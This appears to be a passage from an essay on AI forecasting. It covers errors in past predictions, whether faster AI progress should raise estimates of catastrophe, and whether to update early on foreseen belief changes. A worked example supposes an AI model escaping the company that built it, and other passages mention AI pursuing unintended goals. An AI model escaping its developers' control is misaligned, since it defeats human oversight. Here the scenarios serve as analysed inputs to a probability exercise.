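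A forecaster could have done this calculation at the end of 2025, so Todd's error was foreseeable. It's also the easiest of these errors to correct, since the same misreading would distort a forecast for almost any test in its early stages. But the method isn't reliable enough to trust on its own. The odds on the software test grew only about 3.5-fold over the same year, and some forecasters had been too optimistic about that test because they expected scores to rise rapidly once they began to climb.

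### One bad input

In 2020 Cotra published a forecast based on "biological anchors". She used comparisons such as the computing done by a human brain to estimate how much computing it would take to train a human-level AI, and when AI companies would have that much. Her forecast centered on the 2050s. Scott Alexander argues in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten) that most of her assumptions were right, including the unpopular one that more computing would keep making AI better, but that her forecast date no longer looks plausible.

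He traces the error mainly to the growth of "effective compute", the amount of computing multiplied by how efficiently AI developers use it. Cotra expected it to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. She was fairly close on how much computing companies would buy. She expected better algorithms to add 30 percent a year, but they added about 200 percent.

A simplified calculation shows how much this matters. Alexander describes the model as spanning about twelve orders of magnitude, or a trillionfold increase. If growth stays constant:

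| Inputs | Growth per year | Years to grow a trillionfold |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's figures | 3.6-fold | 21.6 |
| With the amount of computing corrected | 4.7-fold | 17.9 |
| With algorithms corrected | 8.3-fold | 13.1 |
| With both corrected | 10.7-fold | 11.7 |

Correcting the rate of algorithmic progress alone removes 8.5 of the 9.9 years. Alexander reports a fuller version of this exercise by John Crox, who put the real growth rates into Tom Davidson's 2023 update of the model, which moved its date for AGI from 2043 to 2030.

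Some of the error was foreseeable. Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model. She relied mostly on a paper on image recognition, which found that the computing needed to match an old program called AlexNet had halved every 16 months, equivalent to efficiency growing 68 percent a year. She then assumed slower progress for human-level AI because researchers can't work on it as directly as on a narrow test, though she acknowledged that other people might adjust the figure the opposite way. With 68 percent, the calculation above gives 18 years, so her adjustment accounts for 3.6 of the 8.5 years. The other five or so are due to algorithms improving much faster on the hardest tasks than on matching AlexNet, as later research established.

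Critics noticed the weakness before the outcome was clear. The blogger nostalgebraist objected that Cotra's complicated model seemed to depend on one or two rough guesses, and mentioned algorithms almost in passing. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, with two more years of data, added that the model was overconfident because it used single values instead of ranges for its most important inputs. It gave less than a 10 percent chance to AGI arriving as early as many forecasters now expect. Cotra could have used ranges in 2020 without knowing which way the input was wrong.

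### A surprise of less than 4 percent

The AI Futures Project's surprise in November 2026 was different. Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's report a speed-up by a factor of 1.7, to which even Kokotajlo's version of their August model had given less than a 4 percent chance. That speed-up is about 80 percent of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 = 1.74).

The 1.7 figure is inferred from an uncertain estimate, so the model may have been less wrong than it seems. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the total speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzes the tests, and is 1.4 when other companies' models are included. If AI caused 80 percent of the 1.4 speed-up, AI alone would account for a speed-up of only about 1.3. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative,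 according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Other explanations are possible. The same nostalgebraist who criticized Cotra's model points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's models also began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and that nobody credited AI assistance. Anthropic may have had the same jump a year later. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks that more computing power for experiments probably explains some of the acceleration.

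A forecaster who trusted her model should therefore have doubted both the model and the estimate. Suppose she thought there was a 4 percent chance that the true speed-up was at least 1.7. She thinks METR would report a figure like this 60 percent of the time if the speed-up was that large and 10 percent of the time if it wasn't. Her credence should then rise to 0.024/(0.024 + 0.096), or 20 percent. It should rise much further only if she already doubted her model or thinks METR is unlikely to be wrong.

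In August, the month of the forecast, Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ..." (Brinsa 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). That wording left room for a factor of 1.7 and was a reason to give it a probability above 4 percent. Only the private version of Anthropic's report gave the company's central estimate, which was just below 2.

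The same group's *AI 2027* scenario had predicted faster progress than occurred, so this miss doesn't fit a habit of expecting too little. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that the length of coding tasks AI could complete had grown at 0.66 times the pace on the graph published with the scenario, though that graph contained an error. One miss in each direction suggests that the forecasters' ranges were too narrow, but it gives them no reason to add a fixed correction to their next forecast.

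### Does faster progress mean that p(doom) was too low?

Hardly any of these forecasts were about danger. Someone can underestimate FrontierMath by 62 points and still have a sensible p(doom). In Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the step from one to the other takes a few sentences. Zvi Mowshowitz says that if AI begins to improve itself as soon as METR's findings suggest, it would probably kill everyone, though he allows that the estimates could be wrong or that people could stop the AI companies. To get from faster progress to a higher p(doom), a forecaster needs several further premises:

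1. **Skill at AI research leads to broader abilities.** Tadepalli argues that METR's findings concern the automation of AI research and can't settle whether this leads to superintelligence. Progress in other fields may depend on data that AI companies can't collect quickly.
2. **AI that does well on tests can also do long, messy work.** Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares task lengths projected from test scores with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the projections are 33 and 41 times too long.
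3. **Powerful AI is likely to pursue goals its developers didn't intend.** Lifland and colleagues say that companies are not on track to prevent this in an AI that surpasses human researchers. That is a claim about safety research, and a speed-up of 1.7 is no evidence for it unless safety research is falling behind.
4. **People fail to contain or stop such a system.** They may respond to fast progress by slowing down, which would lower the risk.
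5. **Early arrival is more dangerous than late arrival.** A forecaster needs this one only for a p(doom) with no deadline, since an earlier date alone won't raise it. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, as Grace and Stewart (2024) report, researchers disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity.

Suppose a sceptic in 2025 thought there was a 20 percent chance that superhuman AI researchers would arrive by 2028, and a 1 percent chance of catastrophe by then if they did. Her p(doom) for 2028 was 0.2 percent. If she now thinks their arrival is 70 percent likely, her p(doom) should rise to 0.7 percent. To reach 10 percent, she would also have to raise the risk given their arrival from 1 percent to about 14 percent, and AI scores on mathematics tests can't justify that increase.

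METR itself treats the two questions separately. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models of July 2026 was low. It also finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

A few of the forecasts that Epoch AI reviewed were more closely related to danger, because they were about whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of its models' dangerous abilities during 2025. The median forecaster gave a 60 percent chance to a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65 percent for acting autonomously and 30 percent for helping people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. If the questions were independent, these forecasts implied about a 12 percent chance of that result, so it is weak evidence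 that forecasters underestimate dangerous abilities. The ratings also don't show whether anyone will use the abilities to cause a catastrophe, or whether safeguards would prevent it.

The economic forecasts show why such steps shouldn't be skipped. Someone who had known in early 2025 that AI would score 94 percent on FrontierMath and solve hundreds of open problems in mathematics by October 2026 might well have predicted heavy job losses by then. The forecasters who badly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics were still right that most of the economy would carry on as usual.

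## Should one revise now towards where opinion seems to be heading?

A forecaster with a p(doom) of 10 percent notices that her colleagues are growing more worried, and she suspects her own estimate will reach 20 percent by next year. Waiting seems odd, because if she expects to hold a higher credence later and trusts her future judgment, her present estimate is too low and she should raise it today.

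This argument is valid if "expects" refers to an average, because it then restates the reflection principle. Several writers on AI have urged something similar. Joe Carlsmith applies it to fear that a person can foresee. He wants people to worry about powerful AI before they meet it, so that when GPT-6 or its successors arrive they are, on average, as scared as they already were. Connor Leahy, a co-founder of the AI company Conjecture, said more bluntly, "just update all the way, bro". The person who made FutureSearch's chart of AI timelines, having seen so many people move to earlier dates, treats intuitions about how "I or others may update soon" as evidence for revising now.

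### A direction is not an average

Carlsmith warns against taking Leahy's advice to mean that someone who is 95 percent confident of an election result should go straight to 100. That reading confuses the likely direction of the next update with its expected value. The FutureSearch author makes the same mistake by writing that good Bayesians can't predict the direction of their next update.

Running ahead of the crowd can look like skill for a long time. Lewis imagines ten questions on which the consensus is 90 percent. The consensus is well calibrated, so nine of the ten events happen. A bolder forecaster says 99 percent on all ten. Nine times the consensus climbs towards her, and she seems to have seen it coming. Lewis compares the two with the Brier score, which squares the gap between forecast and outcome. In the version he uses, the gap counts twice, once for the event happening and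 once for it not happening, and a lower score is better:

| | Consensus at 90% | Bolder forecaster at 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the nine events that happen | 2 × 0.1² = 0.02 | 2 × 0.01² = 0.0002 |
| The one that doesn't | 2 × 0.9² = 1.62 | 2 × 0.99² = 1.96 |
| **Average over all ten** | **0.180** | **0.196** |

She gains about 0.02 nine times and loses 0.34 once, so she loses overall. Her mistake may also take a while to show. If the questions are independent and resolve one at a time, the first six have a 53 percent chance of all resolving in her favor. Going from 90 to 99 percent improves this score on average only if such events happen more than 94.5 percent of the time, the midpoint of the two forecasts.

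A trend does justify some movement in advance if successive revisions are correlated. Call the correlation r, and assume that revisions are about the same size from one step to the next. After a rise of 10 points, the expected further rise is 10r at the next step, 10r² at the one after that, and so on, if the effect keeps fading at the same rate. The total is

10r / (1 − r).

On popular Metaculus questions, r is perhaps 0.1. If such a forecast has just risen from 10 percent to 20 percent, one should expect it to rise another 1.1 points and settle at about 21 percent. Expecting another 10 points would require an r of 0.5.

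Even 1.1 points may be too many. A rise tended to be followed by a fall on most of the questions in *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?*, and with an r of −0.1 the same formula gives a fall of 0.9 points. These correlations also compare one day's change with the next day's, so they are weak evidence about whether a year of rising worry will be followed by another.

### Which later selves deserve trust?

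Even if the forecaster has correctly foreseen the average later estimate, she still needs a reason to adopt it now. In an example from the philosopher David Christensen (1991), which Briggs discusses, a drug called LSQ makes people 99 percent confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. Someone about to take it knows exactly what she will believe, but this gives her no reason to believe it now. In *Diachronic Rationality*, Maher (1992) gives the everyday example of a person who is right to discount in advance any opinions she may form while drunk. Carlsmith's nervous flyer and the spaghetti eater who will forget her dinner likewise have no reason to adopt the opinions they foresee.

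Briggs gives a formula for these cases. If a forecaster will later have credence r in a claim A, her present credence in A, on that supposition, should be

Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = r) = r − D,

where D is her expected error, the average amount by which r will exceed what her evidence by then would justify. With LSQ, D is the whole of the rise, so she stays where she is.

D can also be small. In another example that Briggs discusses, a magician named Persi is about to say how a fair coin landed. His listener is 90 percent sure that he knows, but he is so eloquent that if he says "heads", she will become certain that the coin landed heads. She should be only 95 percent confident in that case, because there is a 90 percent chance that he knows and a 5 percent chance that he doesn't know but guesses correctly. D is therefore 5 points.

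The hardest cases mix learning with distortion. Briggs imagines an agnostic who may join a PhD program where all the professors are voluntarists, who think people can choose what to believe. She expects she would finish it 90 percent confident that God exists. Whether this should change her belief now depends on whether the program would teach her to notice evidence she has been missing, spoil her judgment, or both.

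Someone about to join an AI safety organization faces a similar question. Suppose her p(doom) is 10 percent and she expects it to be 30 percent after a year in the job. If she thinks half the rise will come from results and arguments that are new to her, and half from wanting to fit in, D is 10 points and she should raise her estimate to 20 percent before she starts. If she thinks the whole rise will come from wanting to fit in, she should stay at 10 percent.

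A later self can deserve trust even if it makes mistakes. Briggs describes "Rational Joe", a character invented by the philosophers Mitchell Green and Christopher Hitchcock, who sometimes misjudges his evidence but expects to err too high as much as too low. His D is zero, so he can defer to his later self. A forecaster whose p(doom) varies with her mood can do the same if the variations cancel out, but they don't cancel out if her estimate jumps at every product launch for no good reason and never comes back down.

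Briggs describes a case in which it is right to revise early, though it may feel wrong. A scientist at a small-town university thinks she has strong evidence for a groundbreaking hypothesis, but she knows that most scientists in her position come to doubt their discoveries within three months, and with good reason. Luc Bovens, who devised an earlier version of the case, offered it as a counterexample to the reflection principle, since expecting evidence against a hypothesis is different from having it. Briggs replies that if the scientist expects to learn only truths and to respond to them properly, she should lower her credence now.

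Briggs is right about this, because what happened to the other scientists is evidence she already has. The same goes for someone who has just read an alarming or reassuring study of AI. If she knows that half of such studies are found to be seriously flawed within a year, she can give this one less weight before anyone has found a flaw in it.

### When the later self knows less

A person can also foresee that her evidence will get worse. Schwarz (2025), in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, describes someone who builds a machine that will make an exact copy of her, including her apparent memories. On Monday she is sure that she went to school as a child. By Saturday the copy exists, and it seems to remember school just as she does. If she matches her beliefs to her present evidence, she can't tell whether she is the original, and her confidence that she ever went to school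 drops to about 50 percent.

She could foresee this on Monday, but it would be absurd to start doubting her schooldays then. Schwarz argues that she shouldn't do so on Saturday either, because she has learned only what she expected, and in his view expected news shouldn't change her beliefs. If her confidence does drop to 50 percent, she will lose money, because a bookmaker can sell her a ticket on Monday for 90 cents that pays $1 if she went to school, and buy it back on Saturday for 60 cents.

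Many philosophers think beliefs should always follow present evidence, and might accept the drop as a consequence of losing information. Schwarz answers that this would let people manipulate their own beliefs. A patient with a lump in her neck could arrange for 100 copies of herself to be made, all with harmless lumps, and become confident that hers was harmless too. He admits that his examples are far-fetched and that the usual view may work well in ordinary situations.

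His argument still applies to forecasting, because it shows that a gap between a present credence and an expected later one can be closed by changing either. Carlsmith warns people not to become much more confident that AI systems are sentient when those systems acquire charming human faces, since anyone can foresee that happening. He advises updating now. But if a charming face is no evidence of sentience, it is better to leave the credence unchanged now and not raise it when the faces arrive.

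### Other people's revisions

The direction of an expected revision matters even less when the revision is someone else's. Suppose a forecaster whose estimate is 25 percent expects a better-informed colleague to move from 10 percent to 20 percent on average. If she trusts the colleague's later judgment more than her own, she should lower her estimate to 20 percent, even though the colleague is raising theirs. She should compare her estimate with the colleague's expected later one and ignore where the colleague started. Daniel Kokotajlo kept his median for AGI at 2027 for about two years while other forecasters moved to earlier dates. They were mostly moving towards his date, which gave him no reason to choose an earlier one.

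The revision must also reflect information or reasoning that she lacks. It gives her no reason to change her estimate if her colleagues are about to read a report she has already read and taken into account, or if they are about to copy one another.

*Do confident short timelines make sense?* reports that its author is heavily influenced by whoever they talked to last. The author's median wait for superintelligence is decades after talking with some colleagues, and less than ten years after talking with Kokotajlo. Someone like this could predict their next revision by knowing whom they will talk to next. But a planned conversation with Kokotajlo is no reason to expect superintelligence sooner now, unless he is likely to say something new. The author would do better to decide how much weight each side's arguments deserve, and then give the same estimate regardless of whom they last talked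 to.

The FutureSearch author's instinct is partly right, though. People who have a strong feeling about where their own estimate is going may have noticed evidence they have not yet counted, as Carlsmith found when he looked at what his 5 percent implied. The remedy is to find that evidence and count it once. Other people's past revisions are a poor substitute, since they were mostly reactions to news that the author had also seen.

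### How would a trend follower have done?

Someone who saw AI timelines shorten in 2023 and 2024, and in January 2025 bet on more of the same, would have been wrong about that year and right about the next. The record of Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland allows a slightly longer test:

| Starting point | Direction of their recent revisions | What they did next |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Earlier | Moved later by the end of the year |
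| January 2026 | Later | Moved earlier by April |
| April 2026 | Earlier | Moved slightly earlier by August |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Moved much earlier by November |

Following the trend gives the right direction in two of the four cases, which is no better than a coin toss. Four cases prove very little, but they don't support the idea that the next revision is easy to foresee. Even when the direction was right, the trend was a poor guide to the size of the revision. In August, Lifland and colleagues reported that their timelines hadn't changed much, and within three months Lifland's had moved by at least two years. Kokotajlo and colleagues had told readers to expect revisions "in both directions", which is a sensible forecast for people who expect to learn a lot but don't know what they will learn.

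Extending a trend in forecast dates soon leads to absurd results. Between 2020 and early 2025, the Metaculus date for AGI moved from about 2070 to 2031, or nearly eight years earlier for each year that passed. At that pace, the forecast would have reached the present date before the end of 2025, but it moved later instead.

The news that changed people's minds was hard to predict from a chart. Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) gives an example from June of that year. Dwarkesh Patel had spent probably more than a hundred hours trying to get language models to do small editing jobs, such as tidying up transcripts, and the experience had lengthened his timelines. Later, Rob Wiblin recorded a video explaining why so many experts had longer timelines than a year before. According to *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026* (2026), opinion was already moving back towards shorter timelines by the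 time he published it.

Lifland's forecast is a better example of revising in advance. The model behind *AI 2027* had a median date of December 2028 for a "superhuman coder", but he published 2030 because he thought the model probably had flaws he hadn't found. He also had a reason to think the resulting error ran in one direction. In August 2026 he was glad he had adjusted the date, because 2030 looked more accurate. By November he thought that an AI able to replace the best human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, so the model's original date may turn out to be closer, even though he had a good reason to adjust it.

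### Working out the number

A forecaster who wonders whether to move now can check with a short calculation:

1. Choose a date and list the results she might see by then, so that exactly one of them will happen. Give each a probability.
2. For each result, write down the credence it would justify. She should picture the result in detail, because danger is easy to underrate from a distance, and then subtract any part of her reaction that she would put down to panic, forgetting or company.
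3. Multiply each credence by the probability of its result, and add up the products.
4. Compare the total with her present number.

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10 percent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. She thinks two developments before 2029 would affect that probability most: AI taking over the research at a leading AI company, and a model escaping from the company that built it.

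| Result by 2029 | Probability | Credence it would justify | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takes over research and a model escapes | 15% | 40% | 6.0% |
| AI takes over research and no model escapes | 45% | 15% | 6.75% |
| A model escapes but people still lead research | 5% | 20% | 1.0% |
| Neither | 35% | 5% | 1.75% |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **15.5%** |

Her numbers are inconsistent, because the average of her future credences, weighted by the probability of each result, is 15.5 percent and her current credence is 10 percent. The calculation doesn't settle which of them she should change. If she is sure of the credences in the third column, she should move to 15.5 percent today. If she wants to keep her 10 percent and her probabilities for the four results, those credences have to fall by about a third on average. Cutting them all in proportion would put her at only 26 percent after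 the worst result and about 10 percent after AI had taken over the research. She has to decide whether she believes those figures. The probabilities in the second column may also be wrong, and she may be able to check some of them against other people's forecasts.

The example also shows why the likely direction of change is a poor guide. At 10 percent, she had a 65 percent chance of moving up by 2029, but if she corrects her estimate to 15.5 percent, she has an 80 percent chance of moving down. Someone who revised upward whenever a rise seemed likely would not know how far to revise.

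A forecaster who considers each possible result in turn can also see how sure she would be after it. A reader asked the AI Futures Project whether data from 2026 would narrow its uncertainty about when the Automated Coder will arrive. The project replied that on average it should, "or else we're messing something up", but that signs of a later arrival might widen the uncertainty, because the remaining probability would be spread over more years.

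A forecaster who does this exercise may find that her old number was badly wrong. She should then correct it, as Carlsmith did with his 5 percent. He suspects that respect for old calculations rarely stops people from changing their minds, and that embarrassment, status and group loyalty matter more. He asks others not to mock people who revise. He also warns people who are nearly certain of doom that they could become so attached to their pessimism that they miss something that would save their lives.
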